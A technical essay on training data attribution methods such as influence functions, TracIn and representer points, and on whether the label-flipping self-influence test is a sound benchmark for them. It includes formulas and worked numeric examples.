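# Self-influence as a test of training-example explanations, and what to test instead

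## How a prediction is traced back to training examples

Training data attribution methods score each training example by its effect on a machine-learning model's behavior. Developers mostly use the scores to explain single predictions. The method ranks the training examples by score and lists those that most raised or lowered the model's loss (its numerical error) on that input. This list is called an influential-example explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians studied how far one unusual data point could shift a fitted regression line, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the statisticians' calculation to neural networks.

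Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive. This is the running example in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), where an imagined model gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18. A common kind of explanation highlights the words that most affected the prediction, perhaps "handsome". But *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) objects that highlighting doesn't explain why those words mattered. The developer wants to know which training reviews led the model to treat such a sentence as praise.

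The answer would be a short list of training reviews, each with its label and a signed score. Madsen and colleagues give an invented example for a different review, which praises a film as the year's best and most unpredictable comedy. In their example, a training review that calls another film "delightfully unpredictable" scores 3.82, and one that complains of a "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy" scores −1.51. Han and colleagues trained a version of the language model BERT on 10,000 film-review sentences and produced real lists for it, including one for a misclassified sentence. Scoring all 10,000 sentences against one typical input took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

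### Loss, gradients and the deletion question

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given label for one example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients on a few examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developer saves partway through training.

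The Hessian is a square table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how its gradient changes as the parameters change. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is why so much of the work in this field goes into ways to avoid computing it in full.

Koh and Liang restate the developer's question as a counterfactual, asking what the model would have predicted without a given training point. The leave-one-out effect measures this directly. It is the loss on the explained example after one training example is deleted and the model retrained, minus the original loss. The deleted example is a proponent of the prediction if the difference is positive, meaning it had been holding the loss down, and an opponent if the difference is negative. These terms come from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training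 Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, who also point out that a "test example" in this literature is whichever example needs explaining, whether or not it comes from a test set.

Papers differ on the sign of an influence score. Koh and Liang's main formula starts with a minus sign because it describes adding weight to a training example, and adding weight to a helpful example lowers the loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) flips the sign so that a positive score means the example is helpful, and the formulas below do the same.

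The label used to compute the loss also matters, especially when the model makes an error. Han and colleagues use the label the model chose. For the misread film review, the proponents are then the training reviews that pushed the model toward "positive", the ones the developer is looking for. If the loss were computed against the correct label, the same reviews would be opponents.

Leave-one-out effects are easy to define but take a lot of computation to measure. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that measuring them for all n examples in a training set takes n + 1 training runs. For the 10,000 film-review sentences, that means training 10,001 models, so developers estimate the effects instead.

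### Six ways to estimate influence

In the table, g_test is the gradient of the loss on the explained example, and g_train is the gradient of the loss on a training example. Both use the final model's parameters unless a checkpoint number k appears. H is the Hessian. The raised dot is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction.

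| Method | Score of one training example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | g_test · H⁻¹ g_train | Final model, inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Sum over checkpoints k of η_k (g_test,k · g_train,k) | Saved checkpoints and step sizes η_k |
| Gradient dot product | g_test · g_train | Final model |
| Gradient cosine | cos(g_test, g_train) | Final model |
| Relative influence | cos(H^(−1/2) g_test, H^(−1/2) g_train) | Final model, inverse Hessian |
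| Representer points | α_train (f_train · f_test) | Last layer only, trained with a penalty on large weights |

**The influence function** estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. If one training example gets a small extra weight ε in the average loss, the best-fitting parameters shift at a rate of −H⁻¹ g_train. Multiplying that rate by g_test gives the rate at which the loss on the explained example changes. Deleting a training example is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is the score in the table divided by n, which doesn't change the ranking. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a correction for how much a change in the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples. An example gets a larger score if it pulls the parameters in a direction that doesn't raise that loss.

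Their worked case, a two-class logistic regression, shows what goes into the number. The score is a product of four factors:

- plus one if the two examples share a label, minus one if they do not;
- the probability the model gives to the wrong label on the explained example;
- the probability it gives to the wrong label on the training example;
- the similarity of the two inputs after rescaling by H⁻¹.

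The third factor gives badly fitted training examples large scores, whichever prediction is being explained. The last factor can be negative, so a training example can be an opponent even if it has the same label as the example being explained.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Deep networks don't have strictly convex losses, and their training doesn't reach the minimum. Koh and Liang add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has an inverse, and they approximate the product H⁻¹ g_test without computing the full Hessian. This approximation has to run again for each prediction a developer wants explained.

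**TracIn**, a method by Garima and colleagues, leaves the training set unchanged and tracks the loss on the explained example during training. Each training step changes this loss slightly, and TracIn attributes the change to the training example used in that step. If every step uses a single example, these changes add up exactly to the total change in loss over training. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the working version adds up this product at a few saved checkpoints.

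TracIn doesn't require a Hessian or a fully converged model, but it does require checkpoints from training, so it can't be used when only the final model is available. Its derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Garima and colleagues expect the checkpoint formula to stay the same under other training algorithms. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider the assumption a weakness and say the method would need significant changes to match popular optimizers such as Adam.

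The **gradient dot product** is TracIn computed at only the final checkpoint, without the step size. It is also the influence function without the Hessian. A large value can mean that the two gradients point the same way, or only that one of them is very long. The **gradient cosine** divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the gradients' directions.

**Relative influence** makes the same correction to the influence function. It divides each score by a measure of how much the training example changes the model overall. Barshan and colleagues had noticed that influence functions return the same few outliers for many different inputs. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Together, the lists contained only 4,869 distinct images, and the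 model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Under relative influence, the number of distinct images rose to 26,430 on average and the probability to 0.928. They offer two measures of overall change, one of which yields the cosine in the table, written here in the notation of *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020). The factor H^(−1/2) is the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when applied twice.

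**Representer points** explain the model's output score for a class, while the other methods explain its loss. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that this score is exactly a weighted sum over the training set if training penalizes the squared size of the last layer's weights and has reached a point where the gradient for those weights is zero. The vector f holds the features that enter the last layer, so f_train · f_test measures how similar the two examples' features are. The weight α_train depends on how strongly the training example's loss still responds to the model's output. Developers can meet both conditions by refitting the last layer of a finished model, which took Yeh and colleagues less than a minute for an image classifier.

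An example with a positive value is called "excitatory" for a class, and one with a negative value is called "inhibitory". For a correct prediction, excitatory examples are proponents and inhibitory examples are opponents. Garima and colleagues note that these roles swap when the model is wrong, because a push toward the wrong class raises the loss on the right one. The method is fast because it uses only the last layer, but Hammoudeh and Lowd describe attacks on training data that leave visible traces only in a network's first layer.

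### What developers use the scores for

Koh and Liang used influence scores to explain a model's error. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children. Inspecting its weights did not help, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. When they computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four training children ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three readmitted children were strong opponents of the correct answer.

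Another use is finding a dataset artifact, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Han and colleagues studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A training pair made of the same sentence twice was among the strongest proponents of one "yes" answer, which suggests that the model relies on shared words.

The scores can also help trace harmful behavior to the training examples that caused it. An attacker might slip examples into a spam filter's training data so that it blocks a competitor's emails. These examples have to be influential to work. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe defenses that search for predictions with a few exceptionally influential training examples, remove those examples and retrain the model.

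The remaining use is cleaning labels. Koh and Liang score each training email by its effect on the model's prediction for that same email, and check the highest scorers first, because a wrongly labeled email tends to have a large effect on its own prediction. This score is called self-influence, and the self-influence test uses the same procedure to grade attribution methods. Label cleaning is the only one of the four uses that self-influence can serve. Tracing the prediction behind a misjudged patient, a suspicious "yes" or a blocked email requires test influence, which scores a training example by its effect on a different example.

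### Why the scores are hard to check

A developer who receives a list of influential reviews can't check it against the true influences, because nobody knows them. For small models, researchers can compute some of them. Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest scores, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. For a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86 over 100 images, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining started from the already trained model. For larger models, retraining soon takes too much compute, and random variation between training runs can hide the effect of deleting a single example.

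Researchers also disagree about which quantity is the true influence. If a training set contains two copies of a review, deleting either may change nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect near zero, while TracIn assigns influence to both. Garima and colleagues count this in TracIn's favor, but a developer deciding whether to delete a single review might prefer the leave-one-out result. Researchers even dispute what influence functions approximate. Hammoudeh and Lowd report an argument by Bae and colleagues that, in deep networks, influence functions approximate the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions close to what they were, rather than the leave-one-out effect. Every practical validation therefore measures an observable stand-in and relies on an argument that the stand-in correlates with correct influence scores.

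An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's prediction, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Hanawa and colleagues treat both as primary requirements and note that no standard test exists for either.

How persuasive an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the model. A tool that returns the training images closest in raw pixels to a new image may look persuasive, but it would return the same images for a trained network and a random one, so it explains nothing about the model. In Koh and Liang's work on a classifier that separates dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognize a particular fish were pictures of dogs. Few users would accept a dog as the reason for calling something a fish, but the explanation is probably faithful. Koh and Liang trained only the network's top layer, which makes the model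 in effect a logistic regression, the setting in which influence functions track retraining best.

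## The self-influence test and the objection to it

Researchers can plant wrong labels in the training data, record where they are, and compare a method's scores with that record. In the self-influence test, they use the method to score every training example against itself, rank the examples by score, and count how many of the planted errors are near the top.

### The protocol

The details vary from paper to paper, but the test usually has these steps:

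1. Pick about 10% of the training examples and change their labels to wrong ones. Researchers call this flipping the labels.
2. Train a model on the corrupted data.
3. Score each training example for its influence on the model's loss on that same example. The loss uses the label in the corrupted data, even where that label is wrong.
4. Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list, checking each one against the record of flipped labels. The record stands in for a person who would recognize a wrong label on sight.
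5. Plot the fraction of all flipped labels found so far against the fraction of the training set inspected.
6. Optionally, correct the flipped labels found so far, retrain the model and plot its accuracy on test data.

Garima and colleagues give two reasons to expect flipped examples near the top. A flipped example is an outlier, so its influence should be large. Training on it also lowers the loss computed against its wrong label, so it should be a proponent of itself. Suppose a photograph of a horse is labeled "automobile". Little else in the training set would lead the model to classify it as an automobile, so if the developer deleted it and retrained, the loss on it would jump. Deleting a correctly labeled horse would change little, because the training set has many other horses that support the same label.

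An inspector who picks examples at random finds flipped labels in proportion to the number inspected, so the chance line is the diagonal of the plot, whatever share of the labels the researcher flips. A perfect ranking would put all the flipped examples first, so with 10% of labels flipped, its curve would reach 100% after the inspector had looked at 10% of the data.

CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, so flipping 10% of the labels creates 5,000 errors. An inspector who checks 20% of the images looks at 10,000, and in random order would find about 1,000 of the errors. If a method's curve reaches 80% at this point, the inspector has found 4,000 errors, four times as many as by chance, and the other 6,000 images inspected had correct labels.

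Some recent papers replace the curve with a single number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

When there are more than two classes, researchers also choose the wrong labels in different ways. To imitate real labeling errors, Garima and colleagues first train a model on the correct data, then give each chosen example the wrong class that this model scores highest. This makes a cat more likely to become a "dog" than a "truck". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same reason for picking the wrong class at random. The test is probably easier to pass with random wrong labels, because a cat looks less like a truck than like a dog.

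### How a cleaning procedure became a benchmark

Koh and Liang introduced the procedure in 2017 as a use for influence functions. They checked the accuracy of influence functions in a separate experiment, by retraining models without single examples. The label experiment was meant to help reviewers who can't check every noisy label find the ones that matter most to the model. Koh and Liang assumed that the reviewer had no test data, so they could not use each example's effect on test data, which would be a natural measure of what matters. As a substitute, they measured each example's effect on its own loss, which is its self-influence.

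They ran the experiment on Enron1, a collection of emails labeled as spam or not spam, with 4,147 for training and 1,035 for testing. The model was a logistic regression on a bag of words, which records the words in an email but ignores their order. They flipped a random 10% of the training labels, or about 415, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

Koh and Liang compared ordering the emails by self-influence with ordering them randomly and ordering them by training loss, starting with the emails whose labels the model fitted worst. Self-influence outperformed both. Training loss is a demanding baseline because a wrong label tends to raise the loss, and computing the loss doesn't require an attribution method.

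A year later, Yeh and colleagues adapted the experiment for representer points, calling it dataset debugging. They flipped 40% of the labels in a two-class task, telling automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10, and test accuracy fell to 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.5. They then simulated a user who corrects labels in the order a method suggests, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

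Yeh and colleagues dropped the feature similarity from the representer value and ranked the images by the absolute size of the coefficient α alone, so their ranking did not use self-influence in the strict sense. It recovered as many flipped labels as influence functions did, but the corrected data produced a more accurate model. The user had evidently found different flipped images with each method, and some of those images did more harm than others. Two methods can therefore have the same detection curve and still differ in how much their corrections improve the model.

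*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) also uses flipped labels, but it assumes that the developer has a small validation set with correct labels. A simulated reviewer first checks the training examples that its method identifies as responsible for the model's errors on that set. On the Enron1 emails, the paper reports better results with this method than with self-influence. The method needs clean data that Koh and Liang assumed the reviewer would not have, but it scores training examples by their effect on other examples, which is closer to how developers use explanations.

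By 2020 the procedure had become a way to evaluate attribution methods. Garima and colleagues describe it as an evaluation technique from earlier papers by Koh and Liang and by Yeh and colleagues, and use it to compare TracIn with influence functions and representer points. In a footnote they call it "just an evaluation approach" and note that some ways of finding wrong labels don't involve influence.

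### The 2020 comparison

For the main comparison, Garima and colleagues trained ResNet-56, a 56-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. With correct labels, it reached 93.4% accuracy on test images. After they flipped 10% of the training labels, test accuracy fell to 87.0%, but accuracy on the corrupted training labels was 99.6%, so the network had learned to reproduce nearly all of the wrong labels.

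TracIn found more than 80% of the flipped labels (more than 4,000 images) in the first 20% of its ranking, while the other two methods found less than 50% (fewer than 2,500). About 1,000 would be expected by chance. TracIn was ahead no matter how much of the ranking the inspector examined, and correcting the labels it found also raised test accuracy more.

The three methods did not work from the same information.

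| Method | Part of the network | Stage of training | What the ranking used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Last layer | Final model | Self-influence, with the inverse Hessian computed directly |
| Representer points | Last layer, refitted | Final model | Absolute size of the coefficient α |
| TracIn | Last layer | Every 30th checkpoint, from the 30th to the 270th | Self-influence, summed over the checkpoints |

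Garima and colleagues limited influence functions to the last layer because the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation. They applied the same limit to TracIn, which makes the comparison fairer in that respect. But TracIn used nine checkpoints from different stages of training, while the other two methods used only the finished model. The result does not show how much of TracIn's lead came from its formula and how much from the extra checkpoints.

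A second comparison used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with 240,000 parameters, which was small enough for Garima and colleagues to apply TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters. TracIn again found more of the flipped labels, so the restriction to the last layer cannot fully explain its lead. Influence functions were still at a disadvantage, because Garima and colleagues had to estimate them with a randomized approximation, and they report significant noise in the scores. They describe no training-loss baseline for either dataset, so it is unclear how many of the flipped labels a ranking by loss would have found.

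Influence functions have done much better elsewhere. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions approximate a quantity other than the leave-one-out effect. They also ran a self-influence test on a tenth of MNIST, with random labels on 10% of the training examples. They ranked the examples once by the quantity they propose and once by influence functions. The first ranking put over 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20%, and the ranking by influence functions gave nearly the same result. TracIn did about as well on CIFAR-10, where influence functions did far worse. But the two tests used different images, implementations and ways of choosing wrong labels, so their scores are hard to compare.

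### The test in 2025

Researchers still use the test. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* applies it to influence functions with 10% of labels flipped, and counts the flipped examples among the top 10% to 50% of the ranking. The paper also ranks the original MNIST images, with no labels flipped, and reports that 16 of the top 20 are "wrongly labeled or ambiguous". That figure depends on the researchers' own reading of the digits, because there is no record of flipped labels to check it against. The paper argues that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than ranking by loss, but describes no experiment comparing the two.

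*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that influence scores can change when the same training data arrives in a different order. Its method collects gradient similarities throughout training, with and without a given example, and measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two collections apart. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in MNIST and plotted the fraction of flipped labels each method found. Their method did only 0.05% better than TracIn. On average, it did 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK, a newer method that resembles influence functions but compresses the gradients with a random projection. Finding flipped labels separated TRAK from the other methods in this case, but could not separate *f-INE* from TracIn.

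Two other papers from 2025 report AUCs. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) propose a method that first replaces the training labels with ones chosen to carry little information about the example being explained. It then returns to the real labels in stages, adding up each training example's effect along the way. They tested it on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels flipped at random. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) propose learning a weight for each part of a network, so that some layers count for more in the attribution score. They corrupted 10% of the labels on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained two networks on them: ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design common in language models.

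| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.869 | Ran out of memory | Not tested | Not tested |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 | 0.544 | 0.713 |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.728 | 0.597 | 0.801 |
| Best result for the paper's new method | 0.885 | 0.736 | 0.677 | 0.836 |

On MNIST, the best and worst AUCs differ by only 0.032, and Yang and colleagues write that "all methods achieve similar AUCs". Each of their datasets contained only 100 flipped labels, so gaps this small may depend on which labels they happened to flip. A researcher could not use these results to choose between influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on MNIST.

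The ImageNet results vary more, but much of the variation comes from the network. TracIn's AUC rises by 0.17 from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16, while switching from TracIn to TRAK adds 0.05 on the first network and 0.09 on the second. On ResNet-18, TracIn is barely better than chance and appears much worse than it did in 2020, but the two papers may not have tested the same calculation, even though both call it TracIn. The formula that Li and colleagues give is a common simplification, the gradient dot product without a sum over checkpoints.

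A method's score in the test can also differ from the score it uses to explain predictions. Yang and colleagues normally choose altered labels to suit the new input whose prediction they are explaining. They could not do this for the self-influence test, so they constructed an altered label for each training example separately. Their AUCs therefore measure a variant that a developer would not use to explain a prediction on a new input.

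### The objection

Madsen and colleagues, whose survey of ways to explain neural language models is the source of the film-review example, object to relying on the test because they find it "somewhat limited". They still call the label-correction experiment, their name for the test, an "appropriate" measure of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, and note that few other kinds of explanation have such a measure. When they review influence functions, they accept Koh and Liang's result as validation.

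The self-influence test measures the influence of a training example on itself. Madsen and colleagues object that most applications don't use explanations in this way. Their example is the discovery of dataset artifacts, which requires test influence. They conclude that future work should also include an experiment by Guo and colleagues that removes influential training examples.

This conclusion also depends on an unstated premise in the survey, that a method can be good at self-influence and poor at test influence. If every method that was good at one were also good at the other, it wouldn't matter that the test measures only self-influence.

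The claim about what the test measures is true by definition, and the claim about how developers use explanations is hard to dispute. Garima and colleagues' paper supports the second claim. After testing TracIn on self-influence, they apply it to new inputs, such as encyclopedia entries and ImageNet photographs, and say that this part of the paper is not meant as an evaluation. Their evidence that TracIn explains predictions on new inputs well is therefore a set of examples that look sensible.

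The exception is label cleaning, where the test measures performance on the actual task, at least if the planted errors resemble real ones. Madsen and colleagues recognize this use too, and one of their examples of evaluating explanations in practice is checking whether they lead to a better model after label correction. Their objection applies when a researcher takes success at finding flipped labels as evidence that a method can also explain why a model misclassified a new film review.

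Success on the test is arguably at least weak evidence of this, because self-influence and test influence usually come from the same formula, with the training example put in place of the new input. A programming error or a poor approximation of the Hessian could make both inaccurate, and the test might reveal it. It would also be hard to trust a method with subtler tasks if it couldn't find a horse labeled "automobile".

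But in the self-influence test, a method only compares each training example with itself, whereas explaining a new prediction requires comparing different examples. To explain the misread film review, a method has to work out which of 10,000 training reviews affected the model's prediction for it. A score that measured only how unusual each training example is could do well on the test, yet it would return the same list for every new input.

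The coefficient α in Yeh and colleagues' experiment comes close to being such a score. For a given class, each training example's α stays the same whichever prediction the developer wants to explain. Ranking by α found as many flipped labels as influence functions did, but a developer can't use α alone to explain why the model misread one review and not another. That requires the complete representer value, which also includes the similarity between the training example and the review, a part the test didn't examine. So a good result on the test doesn't guarantee good explanations of new predictions, although it doesn't follow that the methods researchers actually use fail in this way.

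Madsen and colleagues also regret that nobody had run the experiment on language tasks. They overlook Koh and Liang's original version, which classified emails, though it used logistic regression and the survey is about neural networks. The best-known later results, by Yeh and colleagues and by Garima and colleagues, do use images.

The survey reports no experiment that scores the same methods on both self-influence and test influence. It gives a good reason to expect the two scores to differ, but doesn't estimate how large the difference is or which methods it affects most.

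## What each method computes when an example is scored against itself

In the self-influence test, both gradients in a method's formula come from the same example. This simplifies every formula, and the simplified formulas explain much of how the methods perform on the test.

In the table, g is the example's loss gradient, ‖g‖² is its squared length (the sum of its squared entries), and p is the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label, whether or not that label is right. For representer points, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights and n is the number of training examples.

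| Method | Score of an example against itself | What the ranking depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | ‖g‖² | Gradient length at the end of training |
| TracIn | Sum over checkpoints k of η_k ‖g_k‖² | Gradient length during training |
| Influence function | g · H⁻¹g | Gradient length, with some directions counting for more |
| Gradient cosine | 1 | Nothing, because all examples tie |
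| Relative influence, in its cosine form | 1 | Nothing, because all examples tie |
| Representer points, as researchers rank them in the test | (1 − p) / (2βn) | Training loss |

### Lengths without directions

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle between a vector and itself is zero, and the cosine of zero is one, so a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. When each training example is scored against itself, the gradient dot product therefore ranks examples by the length of their gradients, and TracIn ranks them by a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths from different stages of training.

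A squared length is never negative, so under these formulas every example is a proponent of itself, whether or not it is labeled correctly. Only the size of the score can separate mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones.

The influence function has the same structure with a matrix in the middle. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the dot product and the influence function as one formula in which only this matrix differs. For the dot product it is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and for the influence function it is the inverse Hessian. When they trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the dot product and the influence function ranked the training examples in nearly unrelated orders for the same explained input.

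With the inverse Hessian between the two copies of the gradient, the self-score is still a kind of squared length. The Hessian defines a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. The self-score is the sum of the gradient's squared components along these directions, each divided by the curvature in that direction. A component in a flat direction, where the training loss hardly changes, therefore counts for more than an equally long component in a sharply curved one.

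Damping weakens this adjustment by adding a constant λ to every curvature. When λ is much larger than all the curvatures, every component is divided by nearly the same number, and the score approaches ‖g‖²/λ. Suppose one example's gradient has a squared length of 4 and lies in a direction with curvature 2, while another's has a squared length of 1 and lies in a direction with curvature 0.1. Without damping, their scores are 2 and 10, so the example with the shorter gradient ranks first. With λ at 1, the scores are 1.33 and 0.91, and the order reverses. With λ at 100, they are 0.039 and 0.010, close to the 4-to-1 ratio of the squared lengths.

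In this test, an influence function with heavy damping is thus equivalent to a gradient dot product. TRAK also has a damped inverse matrix in the middle, and the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues on weighting the parts of a network tries five values of the damping term λ, from 0.005 to 50. Scores of this type can be very good at finding wrong labels. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) flips 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and reports an AUC of 0.970 for self-influence scores built on TRAK, with 94.1% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of the ranking. The mislabeled images scored about five times as high as the others on average.

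The gradient cosine divides out both lengths, which are the only quantities the other methods' self-scores depend on. Every example therefore scores exactly 1 against itself, and the method can't rank the examples. If a researcher breaks the ties at random, the expected AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. The same holds for relative influence in the cosine form that Hanawa and colleagues use. Both methods give this result whatever the model or the data, and the gradient cosine is the method that Hanawa and colleagues recommend for explaining new predictions.

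### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression classifies film reviews by two features, the amount of praise and the amount of complaint. Its weights are 1.386 for praise and −1.194 for complaint, with no constant term. A developer wants to know why it labels a certain review positive. The review has features (1, 0), meaning some praise and no complaint, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8.

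Two reviews in the training data are labeled "positive". Review A, with features (1, 0.1), is nearly all praise, and its label is right. Review B, with features (1, 3), has three times as much complaint as praise, and somebody labeled it positive by mistake.

In a logistic regression, the gradient for a review labeled "positive" is the feature vector multiplied by −(1 − p). For the explained review, this gives −0.2 × (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0).

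| | Review A (correct label) | Review B (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0.1) | (1, 3) |
| Probability of the recorded label | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Training loss | 0.25 | 2.30 |
| Gradient | (−0.22, −0.022) | (−0.9, −2.7) |
| Dot product with itself | 0.049 | 8.1 |
| Dot product with the explained review | 0.044 | 0.18 |
| Cosine with itself | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with the explained review | 0.995 | 0.316 |

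The dot product does well on the test. B's self-influence is about 166 times A's, so the mislabeled example ranks first. But the dot product also makes B the leading explanation for the new review, with four times A's score. A developer who asks why the model classified pure praise as positive is shown a review that is mostly complaint. The cosine doesn't separate A from B in the test, but it ranks A far above B as an explanation for the new review.

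B's high score reflects a real effect on the loss. One more small training step on B would reduce the loss on the explained review about four times as much as a step on A. Most of the step on B would change the weight on "complaint", which doesn't affect this review, but B's gradient is so long that even its small relevant part exceeds A's entire contribution. The dot product measures the size of that relevant part, while the cosine measures its share of the whole gradient.

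The problem with the dot product is that B's lead over A hardly depends on the review being explained. B is a stronger proponent than A for every review that the model labels positive, and a stronger opponent for every review that it labels negative, whatever the mix of praise and complaint. Under the cosine, the order depends on the review. When the model predicts "positive", A comes first if the review has little complaint, and B comes first once the complaint exceeds about 0.8 times the praise.

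Garima and colleagues ran into this when they used TracIn to explain how a model classified encyclopedia entries. They removed misclassified training examples from the lists of influential examples "to find a clearer pattern", because such examples have large gradients and are strong proponents or opponents for many different inputs. They did the same for their ImageNet explanations. The self-influence test, which they invented, rewards a method for ranking these same examples first.

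### How close the scores come to training loss

For a logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula has four factors: one for the labels, two probabilities, and a similarity. When an example is scored against itself, the label factor is always +1, the two probabilities multiply to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, and the similarity becomes x · H⁻¹x, a rescaled squared length of the input x. The factor (1 − p)² ranks examples in the same order as training loss, because both (1 − p)² and the loss, −log p, fall as p rises.

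Koh and Liang's experiment on Enron1 also used a logistic regression, where the only information self-influence adds to the loss is the input's rescaled length. The whole advantage of self-influence over training loss there must therefore have come from this length, which tends to be larger for emails with many words or rare ones. An influence function uses only the finished model, although *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* prefers self-influence to loss because it is "rooted in the model's training dynamics".

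For representer points, the coefficient for the recorded label ranks examples in the same order as their loss. In the theorem of Yeh and colleagues, the coefficient α for a class is minus the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the model's output score for that class, divided by 2βn. With the usual classification loss, the derivative for the recorded label is p − 1, so α equals (1 − p)/(2βn). The divisor is the same for every example, so the order depends only on 1 − p, which rises with the loss. For example, when p is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 1 − p is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss is 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11.

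A strict self-influence score would multiply α by the squared length of the example's features. Yeh et al. and Garima et al. leave that factor out and rank by α for the recorded label alone. Their "representer point" rankings therefore order examples by training loss, computed after the model's last layer has been refitted.

The one exception to this equivalence is a refit, also described by Yeh and colleagues, in which the last layer learns to copy an existing model's outputs instead of the training labels. Here α measures the gap between the two models' probabilities, which may not follow the loss. Yeh and colleagues did not use this version to find wrong labels. Garima and colleagues don't seem to have used it either, since they describe a refit that adds a weight penalty to the loss and trains to convergence.

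So the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10 included a method very close to a training-loss baseline, though nobody described it as one. That method found far fewer of the flipped labels than TracIn did.

TracIn's own score in that comparison was also close to a measure of loss. Garima and colleagues applied it to the last layer, where the gradient has the same form as in logistic regression with several classes, which Hanawa and colleagues derive. The squared gradient length is the squared length of the features times the squared length of the residual. The residual lists the model's error on each class, which is p − 1 for the recorded label and the predicted probability for every other class. With ten classes, its squared length is always between 1.1 and 2 times (1 − p)². At any one checkpoint, last-layer TracIn therefore ranks images roughly by training loss, but gives higher scores to images with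 long feature vectors.

If a method uses all the parameters, the factor that multiplies the residual is more complicated. The decomposition in the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues shows that, for a given model, the label still affects an example's gradient only through the residual. The other factor depends on the input and the model, so correcting a wrong label would not change it.

Both rankings were closely tied to training loss, so most of the gap between TracIn and representer points probably came from the one large remaining difference, which is when each method measured that loss.

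### Why earlier checkpoints help

A large network can memorize wrong labels. Once it gives a wrong label a probability close to one, the example's loss is close to zero and its gradient almost disappears. This makes the wrong label hard to detect with any score that uses only the finished model.

The invented probabilities below show the effect for a correctly labeled example and a mislabeled one. To keep the arithmetic simple, both inputs have length 1 and every step size is 1, so each checkpoint adds (1 − p)² to the TracIn score.

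| Checkpoint | Clean example: p | Clean example: contribution | Mislabeled example: p | Mislabeled example: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Final | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.000025 |
| Sum | | 0.093 | | 1.45 |

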